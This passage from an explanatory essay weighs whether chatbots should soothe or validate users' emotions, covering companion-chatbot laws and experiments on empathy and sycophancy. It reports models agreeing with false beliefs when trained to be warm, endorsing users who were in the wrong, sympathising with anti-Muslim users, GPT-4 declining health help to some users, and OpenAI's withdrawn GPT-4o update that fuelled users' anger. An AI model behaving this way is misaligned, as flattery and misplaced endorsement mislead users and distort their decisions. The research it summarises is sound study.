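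Still, a developer's responsibility differs from a friend's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. A friend answers for one remark to someone she knows, whereas a developer chooses training methods and rules for a system that then sends strangers replies nobody at the company has read. It is reasonable to hold the company responsible for a policy, such as training the model to please users. It is harder to hold the company responsible for the sentence that persuaded one woman to drop her complaint, particularly as she may never realise she was right to be angry.

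### What companion-chatbot laws require

Lawmakers have begun to assign this responsibility to companies. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is close to what Véliz wanted. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that something else caused it, and both arguments would be strong in a case about misplaced sympathy.

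California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it human. They must also have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But none of these duties concerns ordinary anger, grief or pride, so an operator could comply while its chatbot soothed every angry user.

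A second California law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, comes closer. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it. The text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, replaces SB 243's rules for minors. From July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling children that it is "capable of emotion", encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or giving them excessive praise that is "disproportionate to the context". The rule on praise comes nearest in either law to testing whether an emotion is fitting, because applying it means judging how much praise a child has earned.

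Adam's Law also conflicts with the idea that a good adviser needs to know your character. By default, the law bars a child's chatbot from carrying over information from earlier conversations, and only a parent can change this. The legislature evidently thought a chatbot that knows a child well was more dangerous than one that doesn't. Children can sue over emotional harm only if it amounts to "serious emotional distress". This excludes the kind of harm that most concerns Curry and Cercas Curry, because a child whom a chatbot has talked out of justified anger is not distressed.

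Other states have similar priorities. Twelve had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists their common themes as disclosure, protection of minors, crisis protocols and a ban on posing as a licensed professional. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that New York went further in October by banning a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s from 1 January 2027. These include simulated emotions and flattery, according to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026). Adults have fewer specific protections, but general consumer law applies to them. Levy also reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

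### From hard decisions to a ban

Deciding which emotions to encourage is difficult, but people do it all the time and often get it wrong. Curry and Cercas Curry rightly replied in the preprint that this does not entitle chatbots to do the same, but the objection has a better version. If the risk of misjudging an emotion made it wrong to comfort someone, friends would have to stop too. Curry and Cercas Curry therefore need a relevant difference between a friend and a chatbot. One possibility is knowledge of the person, but that is a matter of degree. Another is accountability, but the company can take on at least part of it. Scale may be a better candidate, although they do not mention it. A friend with poor judgement misleads a few people, while a model trained to soothe has the same tendency with everyone who uses it.

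A neutral reply doesn't avoid the problem either. If the furious user gets only a summary of employment law, she may calm down, or she may feel dismissed and get angrier. Curry and Cercas Curry's own example of grief implies that neutral replies can affect users. If an onlooker can learn something from a family's failure to validate someone's grief, a user can learn something from a chatbot that ignores hers. They could answer that they object to responses designed to change an emotion, and a neutral one is not. That holds for designers' motives but not for consequences, because a user who gives up her complaint after a cold reply is no better off than one who gives it up after a warm reply.

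"Validating" an emotion can mean telling someone that it is understandable or that it is warranted. Neither commits the speaker to every belief behind the emotion or to whatever the person wants to do next. A chatbot can agree that tsunamis are frightening while correcting the belief about mutations. It can tell the furious user that most people would be upset without agreeing that her manager is a sexist or that she should resign. Curry and Cercas Curry do not draw these distinctions, and their objection is much stronger against calling an emotion warranted than against calling it understandable. Liu and colleagues recommend a similar approach, "emotion support", as an alternative to regulating emotions. However, someone who feels understood may calm down, so support can still regulate emotions. Users may also hear "understandable" as "justified", and only experiments can show how often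 they do.

Brännström and Nieves have designed a formal language that lets developers build some care into how software affects emotions. It describes an emotional state by several factors, including whether the situation suits the person's needs and goals, who is accountable for it, and how much control the person has. Developers specify how each of the system's actions would affect these factors, and which emotional changes the system must never cause. A logic program then works out which sequences of actions obey the rules. The approach depends on an accurate model of the user. It also does not provide the missing value system, because someone still has to choose which changes to forbid. But it forces developers to write their choices down, where others can criticise them.

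Curry and Cercas Curry alternate between calling for a ban and calling for care. They state the "no place" thesis in the introduction and conclusion. In between, they say that people must ask "under which circumstances we ought to enhance or soothe emotions", which implies that such circumstances exist. They end the published version by calling on the research community to agree on "a strategy that minimises harm", although a ban would itself be one. The roles of emotions and the four tests support only the call for care. A ban also requires the premises that chatbots cannot judge whether an emotion is appropriate and that nobody can properly answer for the results. The first premise is disputed, and Véliz's paper counts against the second.

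A complete ban on chatbots regulating emotions would also have some very bad results. Brännström and Nieves mention a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot that seemed to encourage his violent intentions. Under such a ban, the chatbot would not have encouraged him, but it could not have tried to calm him either. A narrower rule that developers should not train a chatbot to improve users' moods as a goal in itself avoids this problem and still follows from the argument about pacifiers.

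## What experiments show about chatbots that validate users

Researchers have since tested several of the things that worried Curry and Cercas Curry, though mostly with other questions in mind.

### Sympathy without judgement

In an early study, *The Illusion of Empathy?*, Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot's sympathy depends on who asks for it. They wrote messages to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, in which the user claimed one of 65 identities. Most came from a chart of social privilege and concerned traits such as religion, wealth and body size, but some were hateful ideologies such as Nazism. In one message, the user insults the chatbot, states their identity, admits to low self-esteem and asks for a compliment.

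Cuadra and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was as empathetic to homophobic users as to gay ones, and to anti-Muslim users as to Muslim ones. It told the anti-Muslim user that confronting such complex emotions took courage, and called it admirable to create space for self-acceptance. They report this equal treatment only for GPT-3.5, but both models usually condemned ideologies such as Nazism until they were instructed to be empathetic, when they often sympathised with the user without addressing the ideology.

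This supports Curry and Cercas Curry's claim that chatbots lack a sound value system, but less than it first seems to, because the user had asked for a compliment and the researchers ran each message through each model only twice, once with the empathy instruction and once without. A homophobic person's low self-esteem may also deserve some sympathy. GPT-3.5's real fault was treating hostility to Muslims as a difficult feeling to accept rather than a belief to question.

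GPT-4 sometimes failed in the opposite way. When a neurotypical user asked for advice on getting health care, it offered six steps and some kind words. But it told neurodivergent, depressed and fat users that it could not help and that they should talk to someone else, such as a mental health professional.

Curry, Cercas Curry and their collaborators ran a test closer to their own premise that models judge emotions badly. For *Angry Men, Sad Women*, they took 7,586 events that people in 37 countries had described in a survey, such as a serious argument with someone dear. They told five models to answer as a man or as a woman and name the main emotion they would feel during each event. The models answered "anger" 13,173 times as men and 7,042 times as women. The survey respondents had named their own emotions, and men's and women's answers did not differ in this way.

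The bias matters because, according to the paper, anger moves people to act, whereas sadness is closer to helplessness. But the set-up probably exaggerates the bias, since some prompts required the models to answer in strict accordance with the nature of the identity, which invites stereotypes. Even so, when a model attributed anger to a man, it attributed anger to a woman in the same situation 53% of the time. The study also concerns which emotion a person is likely to feel, and a model could predict the emotion correctly but misjudge whether it is warranted.

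### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether making a model's style more caring also changes the substance of its answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style. The new versions had more empathy, informality and validating language but were meant to keep the same meaning. The researchers then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o itself, two Llama models from Meta, one from Mistral and one from the Qwen family.

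They compared each warm model with its original on questions with verifiable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more errors in all four areas. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The largest increase was 8.6 points, on the medical questions.

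The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly.

Warm models were also more sycophantic: they agreed more often with users who were wrong. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the claim, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

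Further training can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model got worse at one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often. In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. So the warm style, or something that comes with it, seems responsible. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

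Curry and Cercas Curry worried that an empathetic chatbot would soothe or encourage the wrong emotions, but they did not predict that it would get facts wrong. The finding still bears on their test of whether an emotion is reasonable. Someone who is terrified of tsunamis because they believe tsunamis cause mutations needs a chatbot that corrects the belief, and a warm model is less likely to do so.

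The experiment provides little evidence on the other tests because it measured factual accuracy, not whether a model can tell a warranted emotion from an unwarranted one. Ibrahim and colleagues mention only early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. Anger, the emotion that matters most to Curry and Cercas Curry's argument, did not make the warm models any worse.

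Warmth is also a broader quality than empathy. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the rewritten replies were more informal as well as more empathetic, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. All five models date from 2024, and large developers shape a model's personality in more elaborate ways, so the figures may not hold for current systems. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. If that works, the unreliability comes from how developers have made chatbots warm rather than from warmth itself.

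### What agreement does to users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophantic replies are. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong. On average, 51% of a model's replies supported the poster.

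The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

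The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, but only 50% did after an endorsing one.

These results are the best evidence for Curry and Cercas Curry's fear that misplaced validation has consequences beyond the conversation. They also suggest that the fear should be about endorsement rather than an empathetic tone. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. That fits the distinction between calling an emotion understandable and calling it warranted. However, the experiments on warmth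 suggest that training a model to sound kind may also lead it to endorse what users say.

In the other experiment with imagined disputes, which the researchers added after their 2025 preprint, they varied whether the reply was labeled as written by an AI or by a person. Participants who believed an AI had written it trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. Telling users they are talking to a machine, as companion-chatbot laws require, is therefore unlikely to protect them from bad advice.

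The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, so they cannot separate how much endorsement made people surer of themselves from how much disapproval made them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. This supports the point that a chatbot cannot avoid influencing users by staying neutral.

A more serious problem with the conversations about real conflicts is that nobody knew who was in the right. Being less willing to apologise might be an improvement for a participant whose partner had treated them badly. A chatbot that always pressed users to make amends would fail the woman with a justified complaint about her promotion, much as a soothing one would.

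Participants rated the endorsing replies as higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot for similar questions. Some described it as objective, fair or honest when it had only echoed their views. Cheng and colleagues worry that models trained to satisfy users will therefore become more sycophantic.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI explained that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. In a longer account in May, it acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced negative emotions. This effect was unintended and the opposite of the emotional pacifier that Curry and Cercas Curry describe, but its cause is close to the one they suspected, since OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked.

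### What users gain

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can make people feel better, and that this can be good for them, is a trial of a therapy chatbot called Therabot. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

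Therabot users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more than those of people on a waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users also said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional.

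Therabot is very different from a general-purpose assistant or a companion app. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that developing it took more than 100,000 hours of human work. Its creators trained it on expert-curated dialogues and based it on a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). During the trial, staff monitored the conversations and could step in if a participant was at risk or the chatbot responded badly. Heinz and colleagues caution that companion chatbots have had no such training or evaluation for treating clinical symptoms. Because people on the waiting list got no chatbot, the trial cannot show whether the benefit came from empathetic wording, the therapeutic techniques or daily attention.

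Even so, the trial counts against the thesis that emotion regulation has no place in conversational AI, because a treatment for depression is meant to change painful emotions. Curry and Cercas Curry can reply that they make an exception for psychotherapy. Their reasoning arguably supports that exception better than they realised, because CBT typically asks patients to examine the beliefs behind a feeling, which is close to asking whether the feeling is reasonable. A chatbot that does this well does more than soothe its users.

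Some users value being able to tell a chatbot things they would not tell another person. Cuadra and colleagues quote the journalist Judith Shulevitz, who has told her Google Assistant that she is lonely, which she usually wouldn't confess to anyone but her therapist. They also cite a study in which veterans reported more symptoms of conditions such as post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer that built rapport than on an anonymous checklist. An empathetic manner could therefore help users get treatment, provided that somebody acts on what they disclose.

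Users' satisfaction is weaker evidence of benefit. People know best whether they feel less lonely, but they can't easily tell when a chatbot has misled them about a quarrel. The participants who rated the endorsing chatbot highly had heard less from it about the other person's point of view.

### Deciding when to validate

Dialogue researchers have begun to treat indiscriminate validation as a fault. In *I Understand How You Feel* (2026), Pang, Fu and colleagues define emotional validation as explicitly acknowledging that a user's feelings make sense. They cite evidence that validation between people helps, for instance by making chronic pain less intense. But they warn that language models tend towards "over-validation", which means validating too early, too often or without enough evidence that it is called for.

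They divide the task into recognising a validating reply, deciding when to give one, and wording it. Much of their data comes from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of chats also used in the work that Curry and Cercas Curry criticise. The researchers labelled several thousand replies by hand as validating or not, and trained software to label the rest.

Models were poor at deciding when to validate. The test set had 200 remarks, half of them labelled as calling for validation. A small Llama model from 2024 recommended validation for nearly all the remarks, whether or not they were labelled as calling for it. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, made a similar mistake when the researchers gave it worked examples. Their own detector, MEGUMI, recommended validation much less often but missed about half of the remarks that called for it. Human judges also found the task hard and agreed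 with one another only moderately.

In EmoValidBench, the benchmark Pang and colleagues introduce for the wording of replies, a language model scores each reply on whether it acknowledges the user's feelings, reflects them accurately, avoids judgement, conveys warmth and stays within safe boundaries. The benchmark does not test whether the user's emotion is warranted. When Pang and colleagues write that validation may not be "warranted", they mean that the moment does not call for it. The model is given only the user's message and the reply, so it would have little basis for assessing the emotion even if the researchers asked it to. A reply telling the woman who missed out on promotion that her anger makes sense would get the same score whether or not her manager had discriminated against her.
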